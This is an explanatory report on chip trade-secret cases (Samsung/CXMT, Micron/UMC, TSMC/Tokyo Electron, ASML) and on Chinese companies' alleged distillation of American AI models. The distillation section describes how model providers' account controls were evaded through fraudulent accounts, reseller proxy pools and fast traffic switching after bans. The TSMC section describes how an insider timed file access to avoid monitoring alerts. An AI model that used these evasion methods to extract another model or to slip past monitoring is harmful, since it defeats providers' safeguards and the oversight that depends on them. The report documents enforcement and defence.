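In February 2025 a court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison. That July the Seoul High Court reduced the term to six years, partly because he had cooperated with investigators and, in its view, had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology. The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that the lower courts had wrongly merged separate crimes into one, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. Acquiring a secret, using it and disclosing it are separate offences under Korean law, even when the disclosure is to an accomplice. On 23 April 2026 the High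 Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months, four months more than its earlier sentence, and fined him 200 million won. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it easier to punish members of a recruited team for passing a secret among themselves.

The day before, the Seoul Central District Court had sentenced Jeon to seven years. It ruled that the leaked data was national core technology, a legal category that carries heavier penalties, and that he had conspired in the leak, according to Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Jeon then changed his position, apologised to Samsung and began testifying against others. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years. The court said he had collected information about equipment investment but had not worked directly on development, and that he was helping to establish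 the facts in the other cases, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Six other defendants are still on trial together. Prosecutors have asked for sentences of ten years for Lee, seven for Kang and three to 15 for the other four. The court plans to give its verdict on 17 February 2027.

In his most serious claims, Jeon testified that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had intended from the beginning to develop DRAM by stealing Samsung's recipe, and that the company had no research facilities when it was founded, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. He was one of the first two Korean recruits, so he was in a position to know. But he had also been convicted and was seeking a shorter sentence, which he received partly for his testimony. Convictions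 of the ten people indicted would not amount to a finding against CXMT.

The damage figures also come from prosecutors, who estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone and could eventually cost it tens of trillions. The actual loss depends on how much DRAM CXMT would have sold without the recipe, and how many of its customers would have gone to Samsung instead of SK Hynix or the American company Micron. The courts have accepted that the damage was serious, but they could do so without accepting these figures.

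South Korean authorities also say the theft helped CXMT make high-bandwidth memory for AI processors. CXMT began volume production of HBM2, an older generation, in 2024, about two years earlier than expected, according to TechSpot. A better DRAM process would have helped, but Samsung's DRAM recipe did not cover how to stack the chips, and CXMT still finds this memory hard to make. By October 2026, only 20–30% of its newer HBM3E products worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026).

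### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In another DRAM case, Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company that was building a memory factory, paid the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop the manufacturing process. UMC had hired Stephen Chen, the former head of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, who then recruited other Micron employees. One brought hundreds of files with him, and UMC later admitted that he had used a Micron file to adjust the new process's design rules, which limit how small and how close together a chip's features can be. UMC also admitted that after its IT department found Micron material on another recruit's computer, the team got two laptops that were not connected to the company network.

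American prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua and three individuals in 2018, in a case that included economic espionage charges. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and agreed to pay $60 million and help prosecutors. The fine was large for a trade-secret case, but less than 1% of the $8.75 billion that prosecutors had said the technology might be worth.

Jinhua chose to go to trial. In February 2024 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, acquitted it, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets. The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, because a contractor can use stolen files without its customer knowing. Paying for a process or benefiting from it does not prove that the customer knew how the contractor developed it.

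By then, American export controls had already hurt Jinhua more than a fine was likely to. In October 2018, shortly before prosecutors made the charges public, the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Officials said that Jinhua's production was probably based on American technology and would threaten the American companies that supplied memory for military systems. Equipment makers withdrew their engineers, UMC suspended its work, and Jinhua could not start mass production as planned.

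The restriction worked because a recipe is useless without machines, and Jinhua depended on foreign suppliers to provide and maintain them. It took effect at once and did not require proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The lack of that requirement is also the main objection to the restriction. A court cleared Jinhua of the theft more than five years after the government had stopped its factory.

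### TSMC and Lo Wei-jen

Companies in allied countries have the same disputes. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice-president who helped lead TSMC's development of its most advanced processes, retired in July 2025 after 21 years. TSMC says he told its general counsel he was going to an academic institution. He instead joined Intel, where he had worked before TSMC. In November TSMC sued him in Taiwan, alleging that he was very likely to use its trade secrets or disclose them to Intel. Prosecutors searched his homes soon afterwards, in an investigation that covered possible violations of Taiwan's national security law.

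Intel rejected the allegation. TSMC relied on Lo's confidentiality agreement and on a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for a time after leaving. A former employer can sue under a non-compete without having to prove that the employee stole a particular file, which can be especially useful against a senior executive. Lo could have helped Intel without copying a recipe, because he knew which approaches TSMC had tried and abandoned and could have told a team what not to try.

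Taiwan's government had reasons to protect TSMC, its most important company, but also reasons not to treat Intel as it would treat a Chinese competitor. TSMC makes some of Intel's chips, and the United States, Taiwan's main source of arms, had taken a stake of about 10% in Intel three months before the suit.

### Keeping engineers from leaving

Taiwan tries to stop some recruitment before anyone changes jobs. Chinese companies need government permission to operate there, and investigators raid unapproved offices that recruit for them. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people in an investigation of 11 Chinese technology companies. The bureau alleged that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had used a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary and recruit engineers.

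The raids are one of the less objectionable defences because they target recruiters and leave engineers free to change jobs. They can also disrupt a company's attempt to hire a whole team. But companies can recruit without a local office: an interpreter's offer was enough to bring Jeon to Hefei, and investigators in Taiwan have no power over a company that interviews people online from China.

Non-competes apply to the engineers themselves. Taiwanese law limits them to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation, normally at least half of the employee's salary. Two years may outlast the value of a minor AI training technique, but chip processes can stay valuable for longer. CXMT was still working on the 18-nanometre process seven years after Samsung had introduced it. To enforce the clause, the former employer must find out where the engineer has gone, which is difficult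 if the new employer is officially in another business, such as fertiliser. Once the engineer is in China, a Korean or Taiwanese court can do little to stop the work.

Governments can also restrict travel. Taiwan requires people who have worked on certain sensitive technologies with government funding to get permission to visit China, and the requirement can last up to three years after they leave the work. South Korean law lets companies that hold strategic technologies ask key employees to agree to limits on working for foreign competitors. If the companies fear a leak, they can also ask the government for those employees' travel records. Such rules may give investigators early warning, but they also put innocent people under suspicion, and officials who issue travel permits cannot know what technical knowledge a traveller remembers.

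The harm done by restricting job moves is easier to measure than the thefts prevented. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Locked In?*, studied what happened after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Workers changed jobs about 11% more often, and new hires' pay rose about 4%. Most of these workers were not guarding secrets comparable to a DRAM recipe, so the study cannot show how much harm a narrow restriction on a few senior engineers would do. It suggests that non-competes lower ordinary employees' pay when companies use them widely. California has long refused to enforce almost all non-competes and is still home to many of the leading AI and chip-design companies. These companies have benefited from hiring each other's staff, though some have also lost secrets that way.

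Restrictions on joining a rival are easier to justify when they are short, paid, and limited to people who know the most valuable secrets. The payment compensates the employee and gives the employer a reason not to restrict everyone.

Companies can also pay people enough to stay. The court that first sentenced Jeon counted in his favour that Samsung might not have paid him enough for the obligation to keep its secrets. But retaining engineers this way is much more expensive than hiring them away. CXMT needed only a small number of Samsung's engineers, while Samsung could not know which ones CXMT would approach and would have had to raise pay for everyone who knew an important part of the process. Retention pay also cannot stop engineers who have already left from joining a rival. Lee told the court that he had taken the job in China because he was unemployed and anxious to find work.

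## Leaks through suppliers: TSMC, Tokyo Electron and ASML

An equipment supplier learns part of a chipmaker's process in the ordinary course of business. How evenly an etching machine removes material, for example, depends on the films on the wafer, the shape of the pattern and what earlier steps left behind, so the supplier needs to know something about the customer's recipe to finish adjusting the machine. The supplier's engineers often work inside the customer's factory, and the customer tells them which wafers came out badly. The customer also learns things about the machine that the supplier would not want a competing toolmaker to know.

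This knowledge is valuable to a supplier even though the supplier will never make a chip. A chipmaker usually chooses the machine for each step while it is still developing a process, then buys more of that machine for its production lines, because switching machines would mean testing the step again. The supplier whose machine is chosen can expect years of orders, so it has a strong interest in learning early what the customer needs.

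Suppliers are also attractive targets, since most of them serve several competing chipmakers. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, sells to TSMC but earned roughly 40% of its revenue in China, according to Fortune (2025). Its staff can have conflicts of interest there, though these are not evidence of theft. TrendForce's *TEL Fined $5M in TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a key figure in Tokyo Electron's China business left after the company discovered his links to funds backing Chinese competitors.

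### Photographs of a laptop screen

Chen Li-ming left his job as a yield engineer at TSMC to join the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which wanted to supply etching machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about how etching machines were performing. Tokyo Electron could use this information to improve its own machines and qualify for more steps in the process. Customers do give suppliers some information of this kind, but they decide what to share and when.

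Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, describes two of the meetings, drawing on the court's summary of the facts. In August 2023 Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, met Chen Li-ming in a meeting room for visitors at TSMC's headquarters, opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did much the same at home, opening a file remotely on his laptop.

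Photographing a screen leaves no record of a download, but Wu and Ko still had to open the files on TSMC's systems. TSMC's monitoring detected "abnormal access" to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025 (Bruyas 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*).

TSMC has not explained what the abnormality was. Chang Chung-hsin's legal analysis of the case, *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (2026), collects more detailed accounts from Taiwanese newspapers. They say TSMC's system records who opens which file, from where, on what device and for how long, and raises an alert when someone turns pages at a regular pace. This would catch a person photographing a document page by page, since ordinary readers skip around. The newspapers also say that Chen Li-ming, while still at TSMC, opened 2-nanometre files from home for about three minutes at a time to avoid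 an alert, and took more than 400 photographs. They report that a security camera at a Starbucks later recorded him photographing a colleague's screen, but the meetings Domino Theory describes took place elsewhere, so the newspaper details should be treated with some caution.

The monitoring apparently missed a third source. Starting in May 2024, a TSMC employee named Chen Wei-chieh borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password, opened files in the company database about the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, and sent pictures of them to Chen Li-ming. That process is the generation after 2-nanometre. Some early reports wrongly said 14 nanometres, a much older technology. Prosecutors found this leak only after the first arrests, while examining whether Tokyo Electron Taiwan had done enough to prevent the crime. They found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage, and Chen Li-ming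 then helped them identify who had sent it.

### The sentences

On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted all five individual defendants.

| Defendant | Employer at the time | Conduct | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen Li-ming | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Photographed files on four occasions and received files on another | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC | Sent pictures of 14-angstrom files | 6 years |
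| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC | Opened files for Chen Li-ming to photograph | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC | Opened files for Chen Li-ming to photograph | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted Chen Li-ming's image files | 10 months, suspended |

The sentences differed partly because of what the defendants did after their arrest. Wu and Ko confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. They received three and two years, when prosecutors had asked for nine and seven. Chen Wei-chieh admitted only the objective facts and did not obtain forgiveness. According to Chang, prosecutors did not charge another TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, because they had no sign that he meant the material for use abroad. Without that, they needed a complaint from TSMC, which did not make one. Chang thinks Liao had probably cooperated.

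The court accepted that Chen Li-ming's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", according to AP's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years in Trade Secrets Case*. His ten-year sentence is still about ten times as long as the one Linwei Ding received in California for taking thousands of pages from Google. On 30 July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected two appeals, making the ten-year and six-year terms final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Lu's appeal was still pending.

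Prosecutors charged the engineers under Taiwan's National Security Act, which covers taking listed technology with the intent to use it abroad. Chen Li-ming worked in Taiwan, but his employer belonged to a Japanese group, and that was enough. Prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government would benefit or that the foreign country was hostile. Chang points out that Taiwan developed these laws with China in mind, but that the two prominent cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and, in the dispute over Lo Wei-jen, an American competitor.

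The beneficiary's nationality probably affected how much damage the leak caused. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than the Taiwanese subsidiary and its Japanese parent. A toolmaker that builds a better etching machine for TSMC does TSMC little direct harm. But the machine's other buyers could also benefit from what the toolmaker had learned. The court found that the leak endangered Taiwan's economy because the secrets might spread.

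### What a company has to do to supervise its staff

The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but suspended the fine for three years on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. Tokyo Electron Taiwan was the first company convicted under the amended Act.

Nobody proved that the company had ordered the theft, but under the Act a company is liable for an offence its employee commits in the course of work unless its management did its best to prevent it. According to FilingReader's (2025) summary of the parent company's disclosure, prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron Taiwan had general rules against misusing other companies' secrets but no concrete measures to enforce them. The court agreed that supervision had been inadequate. Tokyo Electron emphasised that neither the court nor its own investigation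 had found any organisational involvement.

Companies in Taiwan had wanted a narrower rule. Chang describes a proposal, which the legislature did not pass, that would have required prosecutors to show that a company knew of the misuse, tolerated or intended it, and gained from it. Tokyo Electron Taiwan would probably have escaped conviction under that test. The argument for the existing rule is that without it, an employer has little reason to ask how its sales staff know so much about a customer, because the employer gets the orders while the employee runs the legal risk. Against this, companies cannot easily tell how much prevention is enough. A Taiwanese ruling summarised by the law firm TIPLO (2026) gives some idea. An employee had used another company's secrets in an internal presentation, and the court held that the employer had not done its best to prevent this because it had taken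 no steps to do so.

Tokyo Electron Taiwan's response to the theft counted in its favour. Lu had deleted the photographs to protect the company or herself, but she came forward after finding that somebody had recovered them, and the company told investigators. It also settled with TSMC, took steps to prevent another leak and replaced its chairman and president. In May 2026 it said it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal*). The fine was small for a group the size of Tokyo Electron, which had earlier said the case had no effect on its financial results. The ten-year sentence is more likely to worry the people who sell its machines.

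### An alleged plan for a company in China

In July 2026 prosecutors indicted another former TSMC employee surnamed Chen, a deputy manager. They say that between May 2023 and February 2024 he planned a semiconductor materials analysis company in China, called CSMAC, and drafted a "Blue Ocean Project" to recruit Taiwanese engineers for it. Materials analysis companies examine samples of chipmakers' products, so CSMAC could have become another supplier able to learn about its customers' processes.

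Prosecutors accuse a former TSMC manager of copying 21 confidential company documents and taking them home to show potential Chinese investors and advisers what he knew, according to *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026). TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered all the documents before any technology reached China. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence. On 22 July a judge ordered him held for three months, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (*涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押*, 2026).

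The alleged link to the Chinese state is Ding Xiaohu, who held a Hong Kong passport. Prosecutors say he recruited the deputy manager through an intermediary and took instructions from a department of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to techsoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China*, Ding died of illness in detention before his own espionage trial was due to end. No court has ruled on the claims about him, and they do not by themselves show that the deputy manager knew whom he was dealing with.

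Liu Yung-yun reports in the Taipei Times that this is Taiwan's first prosecution over an alleged attempt to move national core key technology to China. If the indictment is right, TSMC's controls worked better here than in the Tokyo Electron case, since nothing leaked. But investigators learned of the alleged Chinese plan through a separate investigation of Ding Xiaohu's network. A company can see from its logs that an employee copied 21 documents, but it usually can't tell from them what the employee meant to do with the documents.

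### ASML as the victim

ASML supplies lithography machines to all the leading chipmakers, and its employees have taken secrets from it in several cases. The largest case concerned software that chipmakers use to correct for the way light blurs very small patterns. The software distorts the pattern in advance to get the right shape on the wafer, and it has to be calibrated to each factory's process. ASML's subsidiary in Silicon Valley makes some of the best software of this kind. Former employees of the subsidiary founded a competitor, XTAL, in 2014. A California jury found in 2018 that XTAL had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets, and the following year the court entered a judgment of $845 million. XTAL had already filed for bankruptcy, so ASML had little prospect of collecting the money, though it obtained most of XTAL's intellectual property.

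In 2019 a Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government. ASML rejected this, saying that a handful of its employees had stolen from it to make money, that not all of them were Chinese, and that XTAL had intended to sell its product to one of ASML's customers in South Korea. XTAL did have some Chinese funding, and ASML later warned that a company in Beijing related to XTAL was marketing products that might infringe ASML's rights. Chinese companies may well have benefited, but the California judgment was a civil finding against XTAL and did not hold the Chinese state responsible.

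In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It reported the matter to the authorities and said the employee might have broken export-control rules, though it did not think the loss was material to its business. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the person had gone to work for Huawei. ASML has to employ people in China to install and maintain the machines it sells there, and they need technical documents to do the work.

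In the third case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison in July 2025. He had broken European sanctions against Russia by sharing sensitive chipmaking information with a person there. Sanctions can make such cases simpler to prosecute, because sending the technology to Russia is illegal whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. Russia could not have built an ASML machine from the engineer's files, but it needs much less information to keep older equipment running.

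### Controls between customer and supplier

The basic protection is a confidentiality agreement, which can cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret and set the damages in advance, so the owner does not have to prove its loss. Courts can reduce the amount if it is excessive. These agreements deter companies well, because a supplier caught breaking one may lose its largest customer. They are less of a deterrent to a salesman who expects a personal reward and does not expect anyone to find out.

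Non-compete clauses do little to prevent leaks through suppliers. Under Taiwanese rules, an employer can use them only to keep employees from joining its competitors, and TSMC said that Tokyo Electron was not one. They do not always work against competitors either. Chang describes a TSMC purchasing manager who left in 2016 with a list of companies he could not join and compensation for 18 months. He went to a Chinese memory maker about five months later, and TSMC had to sue.

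Customers and suppliers can also do some of their development in a shared clean room, away from the production line. Imec, a Belgian research centre, runs one where chipmakers and toolmakers test new equipment together. The supplier can learn how its machine behaves on test wafers without seeing a customer's full recipe. This works best early in development. Before mass production, the machine has to handle the customer's real wafers, which have already been through all the earlier steps, and the supplier's engineers then need at least some of the information withheld from them in the shared room.

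A chipmaker can let people view a file without letting them download, print or forward it, but the Tokyo Electron case shows how easily they can photograph the screen with a phone. Chipmakers often ban cameras in their factories, but Wu opened his file in a meeting room and Ko opened his at home. A watermark with the user's name on every page would make the photographs easier to trace, though when Chen Wei-chieh used a colleague's password, it would have shown the colleague's name. The strongest protection is to block remote access to the most valuable files and open them only in rooms where nobody can bring a phone. This slows engineers who have to deal with a fault in the middle of the night.

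Supplier audits could have found the TSMC files in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage before prosecutors did. But a toolmaker cannot let TSMC's inspectors search its servers freely, because the same servers may hold secrets from Samsung or Intel. An independent auditor avoids that problem, but may not recognise a photograph of a 2-nanometre document. If the supplier knows when an audit is coming, someone can also delete the evidence first, as Lu did when she learned that TSMC had discovered the theft.

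Chipmakers cannot enforce any of this by threatening to change suppliers if there is no alternative supplier. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tokyo Electron has competitors in etching, but replacing its machines in a working process would take TSMC time and reduce its yield. That may be one reason the two companies settled.

Suppliers could reduce the risk of leaks by taking fairly modest precautions when they hire from customers. Tokyo Electron Taiwan hired an engineer from TSMC and gave him a job selling to TSMC, where his friends still worked. It could have kept him off that account for a year or two and required a second person to record the source of any technical information from a customer. The supplier would lose some of the benefit of a new hire's knowledge of the customer, which is presumably why many suppliers hire such people.

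## Copying AI models by querying them

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer can collect those answers through the same service that ordinary customers use, so it needs neither an insider nor access to the competitor's files. Ding, Park and Chen Li-ming, by contrast, got their secrets from companies where they or someone they knew worked.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models, calls distillation a legitimate training method. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

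### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. The developer chooses prompts that exercise a skill the student lacks, such as finding bugs in a large program. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher wrote out. It then filters the answers, for instance by running code to see whether it works, and trains the student on what remains.

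A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed these steps on a small scale. Its November 2024 paper describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. The researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report.

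Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each of the teacher's answers, training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity smaller:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*x* is the prompt, and *T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer. *y* with the subscript *t* is the token at position *t*, and *y* with the subscript <*t* is everything before it. θ stands for the student's weights, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token that the student gives a probability of 50% adds about 0.69 to the total, while one it gives 90% adds about 0.11. Training over millions of answers makes the student more and more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

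Everything in the formula comes from the text or the student, so a developer needs neither the teacher's weights nor its internal calculations. The original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, required more from the teacher, because it trained a classifier, such as one for images, to match the probability the teacher gave every possible label. The equivalent for a language model would be to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough to do this. But each answer is a sample drawn from those hidden probabilities, and a large enough collection of samples teaches the student much the same thing.

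Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts at them. Developers use such problems and grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. The distiller gets only an imitation, which is likely to be best at the kinds of task covered by the queries to the original model, and must supply a starting model and the processors to train it.

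### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

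MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using other software. DeepSeek was more interested in reasoning and in having Claude grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, so they would be safe from censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

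Most of the prompts looked ordinary individually, but Anthropic noticed that many accounts were sending near-identical prompts about the same few skills, tens of thousands of times. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and mix the companies' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

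Other American developers made similar complaints the same month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Google also reported attempts to extract its Gemini models' abilities.

By September, Anthropic's figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies.

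| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
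| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

These counts are a poor guide to how much training data each company obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges, but it is unclear how many it could train on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which would not appear as SenseTime's own traffic.

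The forwarding also exposed customers' data. Anthropic says it found working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a user, probably connected with the Chinese military, had given to what they thought was Moonshot's model. If that is correct, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company while copying its model.

### The September advisory

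The American government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

All six Chinese firms named in the US intelligence advisory allegedly distilled versions of Claude. DeepSeek and Moonshot also used OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, while MiniMax used Gemini, and Alibaba and StepFun used GPT. Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, the agencies said. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

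The agencies' most far-reaching claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But heavy use shows only that the companies find distillation worthwhile, not how good their models would have been without it.

Some of the dates in the advisory also conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the models they listed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and R1 came out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their list is still not good evidence about how DeepSeek made the version of R1 that alarmed American investors.

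The NSA, CISA and FBI had a stronger case when they called the $5.6 million that commentators often quote as the cost of DeepSeek's V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had itself stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research.

The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* summarised their position as being that the government tacitly encouraged the campaigns without directing them.

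### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence of distillation is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It reported in November 2026 that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Besides the Shanghai project, it found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. In another paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then used those plans to train a smaller model to do the same.

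According to AsiaOne, government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distil American models. The papers independently confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. They do not confirm the use of fake accounts or the enormous volume of queries, which only the American companies and agencies have reported. Researchers who publish their methods under their own names evidently do not consider this theft, although they may still have broken OpenAI's terms.

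### What 16 million answers cost

If each of the 16 million answers in Anthropic's February account was 2,000 tokens long, they would contain 32 billion tokens in total. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $480,000. By comparison, the team that built Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers, according to Interconnects.

The length of each exchange is a guess. Lambert thinks each might have involved 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would cost between $2.4 million and $6 million in total at the same price. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million at 2,000 tokens each.

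The companies may have paid less than the list price. The American agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and Anthropic says some proxy services use stolen credit cards and access keys. But the estimate leaves out what providers charge for prompts, the proxy services' fees, and the staff who design the prompts and filter the answers. It also leaves out the processors needed to train the student and the cost of building a base model good enough to benefit from the teacher's answers. Access to the teacher may therefore be one of the cheaper parts of the project.

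Copying a model this way is an attractive way to spend money for a company short of processors. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly. Lambert points out that getting access to a banned model is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

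Lambert's view is closer to the second. He wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, but that the quantities taken by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve theirs. The gains vary by skill and can be large where a company has no training method of its own. But adding a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. Distillation also cannot replace most of the work in reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing.

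That assessment predates Anthropic's report of 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone, and larger campaigns could have a larger effect. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but its September report gives no figures. The Chinese companies' persistence is better evidence that the exchanges help. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts serving Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. This suggests that it found the exchanges useful, though they could still be far from essential.

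### Theft, breach of contract or competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models, so a customer who does this without permission breaks a contract. But a company that gets the output through a reseller may never have agreed to that contract, and suing a company in China is difficult in any case. American academics and makers of open models worried about the restriction before the present dispute, but Lambert knows of no action against the smaller ones.

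It is less clear whether distillation is trade-secret theft. An answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hardly secret, and learning from it resembles reverse engineering, which American law allows. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation. The owner's case is probably strongest when a distiller tricks the model into revealing reasoning that the owner hides. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether outputs collected this way can be trade secrets. The article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly because the accounts are fraudulent. Paying with a stolen credit card is also a crime, regardless of what the buyer does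 with the answers.

In April 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" and said China took intellectual property seriously. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments. Alibaba, Meituan and the Shanghai university did not respond to Reuters's questions about their papers.

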